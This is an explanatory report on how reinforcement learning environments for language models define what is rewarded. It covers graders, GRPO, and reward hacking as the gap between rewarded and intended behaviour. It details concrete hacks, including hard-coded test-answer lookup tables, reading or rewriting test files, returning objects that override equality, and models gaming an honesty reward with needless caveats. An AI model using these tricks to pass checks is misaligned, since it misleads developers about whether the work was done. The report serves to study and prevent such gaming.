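# The implicit objective of a reinforcement learning environment: the set of all behaviors it rewards

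## The parts of a reinforcement learning environment

A reinforcement learning environment is software in which an AI model attempts a task and receives a score. A program or another model grades the attempt, and a training algorithm then changes the model slightly, making the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behavior in low-scoring attempts less likely. This training method is called reinforcement learning. Researchers used it to teach programs to play backgammon and video games long before they applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which first learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. According to Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, the current surge in its use on language models began with OpenAI's o1, which the company trained on mathematics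 and coding problems with checkable answers. AI companies now use the same method to teach models to repair software, fill in spreadsheets and operate websites.

The people who build an environment tell the model in words what to do, but the training algorithm works from the score. Which of the model's possible behaviors does the environment reward, and can its builders know?

### From an attempt to a change in the model

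A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights. The larger of the two models in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) has about a trillion of them. A model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), based on the text so far. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text can include commands to run a program or click a button, for example. The environment carries out each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

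An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first thing the model reads to the reward. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training changes the model's weights so that the policy earns more reward on average.

Several algorithms do this. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is simple enough to follow by hand, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, set it out as follows. The model makes $G$ separate attempts at the same task and earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm gives each attempt an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than its group:

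$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of the tokens in attempts with a negative one, harder the larger the advantage. (The full formula also has terms that keep any one update small and stop the model from drifting too far from a reference version.)

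If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Builders therefore want tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the minimum pass rate at 2 or 3%, or at one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

In Xiaomi's report, each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Each attempt ran to roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, the length of a book. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, of which grading took 12.7%. People can read only a tiny fraction of the behavior that a run like this reinforces, so in practice they rely on the grader to evaluate it.

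### Description, actions, rules, grader

Li and colleagues describe an environment with the standard list of mathematical objects from reinforcement learning theory: the possible states of the environment, the possible actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, what the agent can observe, and a factor that discounts later rewards. For language models, it is more convenient to divide an environment into four parts. Barber and Denain note that many builders reserve "environment" for the software the model acts in, and call the prompt and its grader a "task". Here, "environment" covers all four parts.

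The *task description* is the text that tells the model what it should do, such as "find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in this city for these dates" on a copy of Airbnb. It influences the model's behavior the way any other text the model reads does. The behavior it describes may differ from the behavior the grader rewards. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to build web pages. Each task consists of an instruction, a starting set of files and a grader that the model cannot observe. The only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end of the episode.

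The *action space* is everything the agent can do in the environment, whether or not the designer thought of it. It can be much larger than the agent's list of tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists six browser tools as the action space of a web agent, including clicking, typing, choosing an option and navigating to a page. But the typing tool accepts whatever text the model chooses, so the agent can take far more than six actions. An agent with a command line can write and run its own programs.

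The third part is the *transition rules*, which determine what happens after each action. These come from the operating system, the installed software, the files already on the disk, the time limit and the network connection. For example, a download command fetches nothing if the builder has cut the machine off from the internet.

The *grader* assigns the reward. It includes the code or model that computes the reward and everything it reads or runs, such as test files, a stored answer, or the programming language's interpreter. Some papers call it a verifier.

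These parts can vary separately. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) took text games such as Wordle and gave the agent extra tools for listing, reading and writing files. The action space grows from $\mathcal{A}_E$ to $\mathcal{A}_E \cup \mathcal{A}_W$, and the transition rules grow to cover the new actions, but the reward function $R$ stays the same. They also hid a file with the solution among the others, so the agent could win Wordle by opening it.

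### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one. This suits mathematics problems with a numerical result, but matching can also grade more complex tasks. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the environment presents a faulty configuration for an AI training job, and the model must return the fault, some intermediate quantities and the corrected settings in a fixed format. The grader recomputes the right values and gives partial credit for each. Xiaomi also grades some of its cybersecurity tasks by matching. The model must construct an input that triggers a particular known bug, and the grader checks that the crash has the right type and location.

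Code is usually graded with *unit tests*, small programs that run the submitted code and check its output. For bug repair, some tests typically fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others pass before it and must still pass afterward. Different programs can pass all the tests and get the same score, though one researcher told Barber and Denain that some of these solutions reflect better engineering decisions than others.

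For work with no single right output, such as a slide deck or a legal memo, builders have a second language model score the output against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. In Xiaomi's environments for office work, code checks database values and file formats, and a language model judges the open-ended content one yes-or-no item at a time. For visual design, Xiaomi's grader also compares several attempts at the same request, because fixed rules capture taste poorly.

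Proof checkers are the strictest kind of grader. The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows logically. This removes nearly all doubt about whether the proof is valid. But someone still has to write the formal statement to be proved, and the checker cannot check whether that statement matches the theorem they intended.

### A small example: sorting a list

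An environment small enough to hold in the head will be useful throughout. Its task description reads: "Write a Python function `sort_list(xs)` that returns the numbers in `xs` in ascending order." The model's only actions are to write text and to end its answer. When the answer ends, the environment saves the function to a file. The grader then runs the function on three test lists and compares the results with stored answers:

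| Test list | Stored answer |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [10, -4, 7, 0] | [-4, 0, 7, 10] |
| [5, 5, 1] | [1, 5, 5] |

If all three results match, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. The model does not get to read the test lists.

Suppose a small, weak model makes 16 attempts. In one, it writes a few lines of reasoning, then a function that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of a new list. The grader runs this function on the three tests, gets three matches, and assigns a reward of 1. In another attempt, the model converts the list to a Python set before sorting it. Sets drop duplicates, so the function returns [1, 5] on the third test and the attempt earns 0.

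If four of the 16 attempts earn the reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm makes all the tokens of the four successful attempts more probable, including the sorting method, the opening remarks, the variable names and any mistake that did not affect the three tests. This is because each attempt gets a single number, which does not show why the attempt succeeded. The model then becomes slightly more likely to write something similar when given this prompt or one like it. Later sections use "the rewarded set" to mean all the episodes that would earn a 1 here, including those no model has yet produced.

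### Who builds environments, and how fast

AI companies build many environments themselves and buy many more. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026, nearly all of them young firms with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire developers to copy the interfaces of well-known websites, at about $20,000 a copy, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned prices around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Most individual tasks sell for between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on one task, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

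Estimates of the whole market disagree, partly because they count different things. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year, and projects that the company's total spending on environments will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Growth at that rate would still leave Anthropic's spending well below $1 billion. Wing VC has no obvious reason to underestimate the market, because it is an investor in one of the sellers, Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

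The older data companies are larger. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write training material, took in $614 million from all its work, including environments, in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that develop AI models, according to figures from The Information reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor expanded its work on environments that July by buying Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Chinese laboratories also buy from American firms. The six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these firms on data of every kind, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

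Much of the work is done in a hurry. The large data companies can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this is the main value they add. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of professionals who train AI models, follows a writer whose first Mercor project paused two days after she started and then ended. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed. This is only one case, but it fits the complaint from people who buy and sell environments that quality control is the hard part of scaling up. One laboratory researcher said that most copies of websites are buggy, hastily generated with AI, and useless for training.

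Automation can produce far more tasks than people can write by hand. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that drew 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes on the software-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), language models write both the tasks and the programs that grade them. *Tev* (2026) describes a method that builds each task backward from a known correct result and has yielded 1,170 environments in seven fields.

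At this volume the builders need an automatic check on the graders, and the usual one is modest. *UI-Mate* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, states it as a pair of equations. If $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the starting state, $\mathcal{E}^*$ a finished state that the builder knows to be correct, and $R$ the grader, then

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1.$$

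SWE-rebench similarly requires that some tests fail before the original programmer's fix and that they all pass after it. This kind of check determines the grader's output only for the starting state and the reference solution. A model in training can reach a vast number of other states, and the check doesn't constrain the reward for any of them. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage to find graders that agree with the reference solution but fail to capture the instruction.

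Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the most important quality in an environment is resistance to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward in a way the designer would not accept. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Even though the small environment of faulty training configurations had fixed answers and no model judge, its first version still revealed the answers in data attached to the prompt, and a crude keyword-matching rule scored a perfect 1.000. After the developers fixed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296.

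## The implicit objective defined as the set of rewarded behaviors

The keyword rule earned full marks on the faulty training configurations, though nobody intended it to. While the leak lasted, copying the values was as much a part of the environment's objective as working them out. Two sets are enough to state this exactly.

### Rewarded and intended episodes

Start with a grader that gives either 1 or 0. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possible episodes, meaning every sequence of actions and results that the action space and the transition rules allow, including sequences that no model will ever produce. Write $r(\tau)$ for the reward of an episode $\tau$. The *rewarded set* is

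$$\mathcal{R} = \{\tau \in \Omega : r(\tau) = 1\}.$$

The *intended set* $\mathcal{I}$ contains the episodes that the designer would accept as doing the task. A *false acceptance* is an episode in $\mathcal{R} \setminus \mathcal{I}$, which earns the reward although the designer would not accept it. Reward hacking means earning reward through a false acceptance. A *false rejection* is an episode in $\mathcal{I} \setminus \mathcal{R}$, which does the task but earns no reward. The *implicit objective* of the environment is to produce any one of the episodes in $\mathcal{R}$.

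The small sorting environment contains errors of both kinds. Its description specifies a function that "returns the numbers in `xs` in ascending order". If a model writes a function that returns them as a Python tuple, (1, 2, 3), instead of a list, [1, 2, 3], the grader assigns 0 because Python does not treat the two as equal, though the designer might well accept the answer. Now suppose a model writes a bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, but the function mistakenly stops after two passes. Two passes are enough for all three test lists, so the function earns 1, even though it returns [2, 1, 3, 4] when given [4, 3, 2, 1].

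That bubble sort involves no trickery, and the definition doesn't require any. The research group EleutherAI encountered the same issue when it tried to measure hacking as the gap between the rewards from a secure grader and an insecure one. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that part of this gap can come from honest attempts at a program with bugs that the tests are too limited to catch.

False rejections can be common even in careful work. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, reviewed by expert mathematicians and meant for testing models, not training them. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions. If a model were trained on a problem with a wrong stored answer, correct reasoning would get no reward, and only episodes that reached the wrong answer would be rewarded.

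### What expected reward measures

A policy $\pi$ gives each possible episode a probability $P_\pi(\tau)$. Training tries to raise the expected reward, and with a yes-or-no grader this has a simple meaning:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau \in \Omega} P_\pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) = P_\pi(\mathcal{R}) = P_\pi(\mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{I}) + P_\pi(\mathcal{R} \setminus \mathcal{I}).$$

The terms with $r(\tau) = 0$ vanish, so the sum is the probability that an episode is in the rewarded set. That probability is the chance of a correct episode plus the chance of a hack, and the expected reward depends only on their total. A policy that is correct 60% of the time and otherwise fails has an expected reward of 0.6. So does a policy that is correct 10% of the time and hacks 50% of the time. A policy that is never correct and hacks 61% of the time has a higher expected reward than either.

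Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, build their analysis on this partition. They assume that there are no false rejections, and they describe a policy by two numbers: $p$, the probability that the grader accepts a response, and $q$, the share of hacks among the accepted responses. Correct responses then have probability $p(1-q)$. In their idealized, noise-free version of training, $p$ can never fall, but $q$ can go either way. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while $q$ rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The reward curve goes up, and correctness goes down from 0.45 to 0.36. Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for the rates of change, they show that a stretch of training with rising reward and falling correctness exists exactly when, at some moment,

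$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted responses are shifting toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more responses overall. Moya and colleagues also find that hacking tends to reinforce itself. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the larger their share, the more the update favors hacks. Learning to answer correctly can outweigh this effect if it happens to make the model less likely to hack. But the policy produces the data it learns from, and the recorded rewards don't show which accepted responses are hacks.

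A single false acceptance by the grader is enough for a change of policy to raise reward while lowering correctness. Take a hack $h$ that the grader rewards, a correct and rewarded episode $g$, and a failed episode $n$. Policy A produces $g$ half the time and $n$ half the time, so its reward and correctness are both 0.5. Policy B produces $h$ 60% of the time and $n$ otherwise, so its reward is 0.6 and its correctness is 0. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a much more general version of this result. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If every policy is available, including those that choose at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The result covers all possible policies,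 but training starts from one particular model and reaches only some of them.

### Why the grader and the action space fix the objective

The claim that an environment's real objective is its rewarded set rests on a short argument:

1. Given the episodes that a model produces, training changes the model according to their rewards.
2. The grader computes each reward from what it reads and runs.
3. What the grader reads and runs depends on what the agent can bring about in the environment.
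4. So the grader, together with what the agent can do and what follows from it, determines which behavior training makes more likely.

That training follows the rewards is a matter of mathematics for the common algorithms. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state the basic identity, in which $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\theta$ the model's weights and $b$ any baseline that does not depend on the response:

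$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)].$$

The left side is the average update, which makes each response more or less probable according to how far its reward is above or below the baseline. The right side is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The designer's intention does not appear in the formula. The extra terms that keep the model close to a reference version discourage some hacks, but only because the reference version rarely produced them.

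When developers monitor a training run and step in, they change the environment. If an automatic filter discards suspicious episodes before the update, the filter is part of the grader. If an engineer notices a hack and rewrites the tests, the environment has a new rewarded set from then on.

Because the grader depends on what it reads, two episodes that leave the same evidence earn the same reward. In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which came closer to grasping an object, and the robot learned from their judgments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that one viewpoint. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to see, which changed the evidence and therefore the set of rewarded behaviors.

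The implicit objective depends on what the agent can bring about, so a developer can change the objective without changing the grader. Dharna and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II battles in which several agents must work together. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units' hit points and shields, which is a reasonable proxy for winning against most units. But Protoss units regrow their shields, so the same rule rewarded the agents for holding off from killing them, waiting for the shields to recover, and then shooting again. The agents learned to do this. Roth's group changed the objective of Wordle in a similar way by adding file tools.

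The task description is not part of the chain unless the grader reads it, as a model judge with a rubric may, but it does affect what the model tries. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the description, for example by changing one expected output from 2 to 3. Any program that passes such tests must violate the description, so every pass is a false acceptance. The researchers tried four prompts on one group of these tasks. GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. OpenAI's o3 went from more than 85% to 33%. Roth and colleagues likewise found that forbidding hacks made all five of their models hack less but did not bring the rate to zero.

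The tests were identical under all four prompts, so the same programs could pass them. Nobody trained a model on these tasks, but if o3 were trained under the strict prompt, all its rewards would come from the 33% of attempts that passed by hacking. Even at GPT-5's 1% rate, about one in seven groups of 16 attempts would contain a pass, which the algorithm would reinforce. The strict prompt makes hacks rarer at the start of training but doesn't stop training from making them more common.

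All of this concerns what training makes more likely. Whether the resulting model *wants* reward, or anything else, is a separate matter.

### One grader, three action spaces

The sorting environment illustrates this if we keep the grader and its three tests the same and change only what the agent can do.

Suppose first that the agent can only submit code. (Suppose too that the grader runs the function where it cannot open any files.) The rewarded set already contains this program:

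```
def sort_list(xs):
    table = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
             (10, -4, 7, 0): [-4, 0, 7, 10],
             (5, 5, 1): [1, 5, 5]}
    return table.get(tuple(xs), [])
```

A lookup table that stores the three test answers and returns an empty list for any other input gets the same score of 1 as a real sorting function. But the test lists are hidden from the model, so it could only produce this table by guessing them. Even given the lengths of the lists and the fact that their ten numbers are all whole numbers from −10 to 10, a random guess would be right about once in 17 trillion attempts, so no training run will find the table by chance.

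Suppose the agent can also read the test file. The same functions pass, but the agent is now far more likely to find the one that looks up its answers in a table, because it can copy the three lists and their answers from the file. This hack was practically out of reach before, but for a weak model it may now be easier than writing a sorting function.

If the agent can also edit the test file, any function can earn the reward. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged passes if the agent replaces the stored answers with [3, 1, 2], [10, -4, 7, 0] and [5, 5, 1]. The agent can do the same for any other function that returns something, by storing that function's outputs as the answers.

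| What the agent can do | Functions that can earn the reward | What a lookup table takes |
|---|---|---|
| Submit code | Those whose results match the three stored answers | Guessing ten numbers |
| Also read the test file | The same ones | Copying from a file |
| Also edit the test file | Any function that returns a result | No longer needed |

Zhong and colleagues tested nearly the same three arrangements on altered versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug repairs. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in which the tests contradicted one another. Making the tests read-only stopped models from rewriting them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1 because that was its usual method. Some models still wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the altered tasks to nearly zero,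 but models also did worse on the original tasks.

One of the surviving methods shows that submitting code gives an agent more possible actions than it seems to. Instead of a number, a model can return an object that redefines equality, so that Python's comparison is true whatever the expected value is. In the sorting environment, a function that returns such an object would pass all three tests without using any information about them. The agent has no tool for changing the comparison, but the grader runs the agent's code and then compares the output using the equality method which that code defines.

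*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a real sorting case that predates language models. MIT Lincoln Labs tried to fix a faulty sorting program with GenProg, which repairs programs by simulated evolution, keeping the variants that pass the most tests. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, since an empty list has nothing out of order. An empty list would fail if the tests compared the output with stored answers. In another experiment the paper reports, the correct outputs were stored in text files, and one evolved program deleted them. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors.

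### Why a finite test suite always accepts some wrong program

More tests would catch the bubble sort that stops too early, but if the number of possible inputs is unlimited, no finite number of tests can catch every incorrect program.

Let $f$ be the correct function, and let the tests check it on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with the correct output $f(x_i)$ stored for each. There are infinitely many inputs and only $n$ tests, so there is an input $x^*$ that no test uses. Define

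$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \neq x^* \\ \text{any wrong output} & \text{if } x = x^*. \end{cases}$$

The suite accepts $g$ because it gives the same output as $f$ on every test, even though it is wrong on $x^*$. In Python, $g$ is a correct sorting function with one extra line at the top that returns an empty list if the input is [8, 6, 7]. Since there are infinitely many choices for $x^*$, there are infinitely many such programs.

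A grader that draws fresh random tests each time still rewards some incorrect programs. The probabilities of all possible inputs add up to 1, so some inputs must be arbitrarily rare. If an input $x^*$ comes up once in a billion draws, a program that is wrong only on $x^*$ passes 1,000 random tests at least 99.9999% of the time.

The proof requires an unlimited set of possible inputs. A real computer can accept only finitely many, but testing them all is still infeasible, since there are more than $10^{192}$ lists of ten 64-bit integers alone. The proof also assumes that the grader judges a program only by running it on examples, so it does not apply to a proof checker that verifies an argument about every input at once.

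Most of the programs the proof supplies don't matter in practice. There is no reason to expect a model to write a function that fails only on [8, 6, 7], and a designer might not care if it did. The proof shows that false acceptances exist in every environment of this kind, but not that training will find them or that they will matter if it does.

### Graded scores, noisy judges and mixed rewards

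A set has members and non-members, and many graders are not that tidy. When scores run from 0 to 1, the rewarded set becomes a family of sets, one for each threshold. If $\mathcal{R}_c$ contains the episodes that score at least $c$, then

$$J(\pi) = \int_0^1 P_\pi(\mathcal{R}_c)\, dc.$$

Expected reward is now the probability that the agent's behavior is in the set, averaged over all thresholds. The objective still depends only on the scores and on what the agent can do.

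The algorithm has no fixed cutoff for which scores count as "rewarded". The word means something like "scored above the model's other attempts at the moment". Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 0.3 and 0. The average is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the group-relative advantages are −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Bay and Yearick discuss a variant called Dr. GRPO that skips the division, so the 0.3 gets +0.225 and a full 1 would get +0.75. If the scores are instead 1, 1, 0.3 and 1, the standard formula gives the 0.3 an advantage of −1.73, and the algorithm makes that attempt less likely.

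A lone 0.3 like this often comes from a reward with several terms. Suppose a grader gives 0.7 for passing the tests and 0.3 for a neatly formatted answer. A model that can't yet pass the tests can earn reward only for formatting. The weighted sum determines the objective, and optimizing it need not improve the term the designer cares about most. NetHack, a dungeon game, is a well-known case. Winning is so rare that agents would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, as Dharna and colleagues describe, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

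A model judge may give the same memo a 1 today and a 0 tomorrow. For such a judge, it is natural to replace membership in the set with the probability $a(\tau)$ that the judge accepts episode $\tau$, and expected reward is the average of $a(\tau)$. If the judge accepts a bad memo 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that it accepts at least one of 16 bad memos, and a lone acceptance in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87. If all bad memos are equally likely to be accepted, the resulting updates roughly cancel out over many groups. If some feature of the text makes acceptance even slightly more likely, the updates favoring that feature add up. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a reward model that OpenAI built to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the trained models brought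 up goblins.

Laboratories also train on many environments at once. The objective of the mixture is a weighted sum, $\sum_e w_e P_\pi(\mathcal{R}_e)$, where $w_e$ is the weight of environment $e$ and $\mathcal{R}_e$ its rewarded set. If the model can tell the environments apart, it can in principle do well in each. If it can't tell two of them apart and they reward different things, it has to trade one off against the other, and the weights determine which it favors. The designer does not fully control these weights. Bay and Yearick calculate that on a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the training signal from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

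The definition can handle all these cases if a score or a probability replaces set membership. But no set of single episodes can represent a reward that depends on the model's other attempts, because that reward belongs to the whole group. Developers use such rewards to encourage variety, giving an answer more if it differs from the rest of its group. Xiaomi's grader for visual design also judges attempts against one another. Defining a rewarded set of groups would not fully describe what training optimizes, because the usual algorithm, GRPO, does not maximize the group's reward either, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. An answer affects the other answers' rewards as well as its own, and to raise the group's total, the update should count that effect with a weight of +1. With groups of size $K$, GRPO counts it with a weight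 of $-1/(K-1)$, so it favors answers that lower the other answers' rewards.

For example, suppose a group has two answers, each with a quality of 0.8, and a bonus for variety triples the reward when they differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. Either way the two rewards are equal, so both advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect. Gao and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. Under GRPO with two attempts per question, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.49 as the model converged on the majority answer. With the same rewards and a corrected algorithm, the error fell to 0.08. The grader and the action space therefore determine what an environment rewards, but for rewards of this kind, one must also know the training algorithm to say what the model is being pushed toward.

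### Intentions without a sharp boundary

Code defines the rewarded set exactly, but the intended set depends on what a person would accept, which people often haven't decided. For example, a model might solve the sorting task with one line, `return sorted(xs)`, which calls Python's built-in sorting function. Most designers would accept this, but one who wanted to teach the model to write sorting algorithms might not, and another might never have thought about it.

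In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues place two surprising behaviors on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable novelty, and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between them. The undesirable one came from a robot arm that was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down, which put that face on top. The desirable one is Move 37 from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team, later recalled that players thought the operator had made a mistake. By convention, that kind of move was played on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth and went on to win the game.

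Anyone who knows what the designers wanted can tell Move 37 from the flipped block. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go by legal moves, and Move 37 was a legal move in a game that it won. The arm's designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one, but the arm flipped the red block instead. Surprise and reward don't distinguish the two cases, because both behaviors were surprising and both led to high reward, so someone has to look at the behavior and judge it. Often nobody makes that judgment until the behavior appears, since presumably nobody had an opinion about flipping the block before the arm did it.

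The definition needs a small repair to handle the middle of the spectrum. Let $\mathcal{I}^-$ be the episodes that the designer would clearly accept, and let $\mathcal{I}^+$ be those that the designer would not clearly refuse. A rewarded episode outside $\mathcal{I}^+$, such as the lookup table, is clearly a false acceptance. A rewarded episode in $\mathcal{I}^+$ but not in $\mathcal{I}^-$, such as the one-line call to `sorted` in an exercise about algorithms, is disputed, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it is a hack. The designer must still decide whether the grader rewards such episodes, and training will follow that decision.

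### From a boat race to misspecification

People who evolve programs and simulated creatures knew this idea long before language models. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of such stories and observed that researchers often learn from evolution that they asked for something quite different from what they thought.

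The standard example in reinforcement learning is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The player is supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Clark and Amodei attribute this to a misspecified reward function. Dharna and colleagues conclude more broadly that one must look at the whole environment. The points led the agent to circle instead of finishing the race only because the targets reappeared and the course had a lagoon.

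A year later, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, asked what an agent should do if it knows that its reward function may be wrong. Their answer is to treat the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer who truly wants $w^*$ will write down a reward $\tilde w$ with a probability that depends on how well it works in the training environment $\tilde M$:

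$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_{w^*}(\tilde w, \tilde M)\big).$$

Here $V_{w^*}(\tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the true value, according to $w^*$, of the behavior that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent reasons backward from $\tilde w$ to the possible $w^*$. In the paper's example, the designer sets rewards for grass, dirt and a target, and the training maps contain no lava. An agent that takes the reward literally drives through any lava it later meets. An agent that reasons backward infers that a designer who hated lava and a designer who didn't care about it would have written the same reward, so it steers around the lava to be safe. In this report's terms, the second agent tries to infer the intended set from a grader that only partly reveals it. Ordinary training has no such step, and the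 grader's output defines success.

Krakovna and colleagues widened the notion of a task specification to include the training environment as well as the reward. They argue that a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground exposed a false assumption about the simulator's physics, one the designer may never have consciously made. They attribute such behavior to the misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The idea now appears in a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which states that a policy optimizes the reward actually implemented, whatever its designer had in mind.

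On the strongest version of this view, "hacking" is the wrong word, because the agent has only found an episode that the environment rewards, and the developers should object to the environment instead. This follows from the definitions, since every hack belongs to $\mathcal{R}$. But the fault need not lie in the reward formula. The boat's designers could have removed the lagoon circuit from the rewarded set either by rewarding progress along the course or by stopping the targets from coming back. Neither change would have guaranteed that the rest of the set was sound. Similarly, after the StarCraft researchers fixed the exploit with the regrowing shields, their agents broke the simulator.

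## Why the task description does not show what is rewarded

Developers have published several cases in which the task description was mostly sensible, but training reinforced behavior that nothing in it suggested. Someone who wants to know what an environment rewards will probably read the description first, since it is short and in plain English, while the grader may run to thousands of lines of code.

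### Graders that measure a stand-in

Many of the qualities a developer wants are hard to measure, so the grader measures something that usually goes with them. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with a reward meant to encourage honesty, but the model kept gaming it by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Presumably the grader had to judge honesty from the text of the answer. Honest answers to hard questions often contain caveats, so a grader that looks for signs of honesty will tend to reward caveats, including unnecessary ones.

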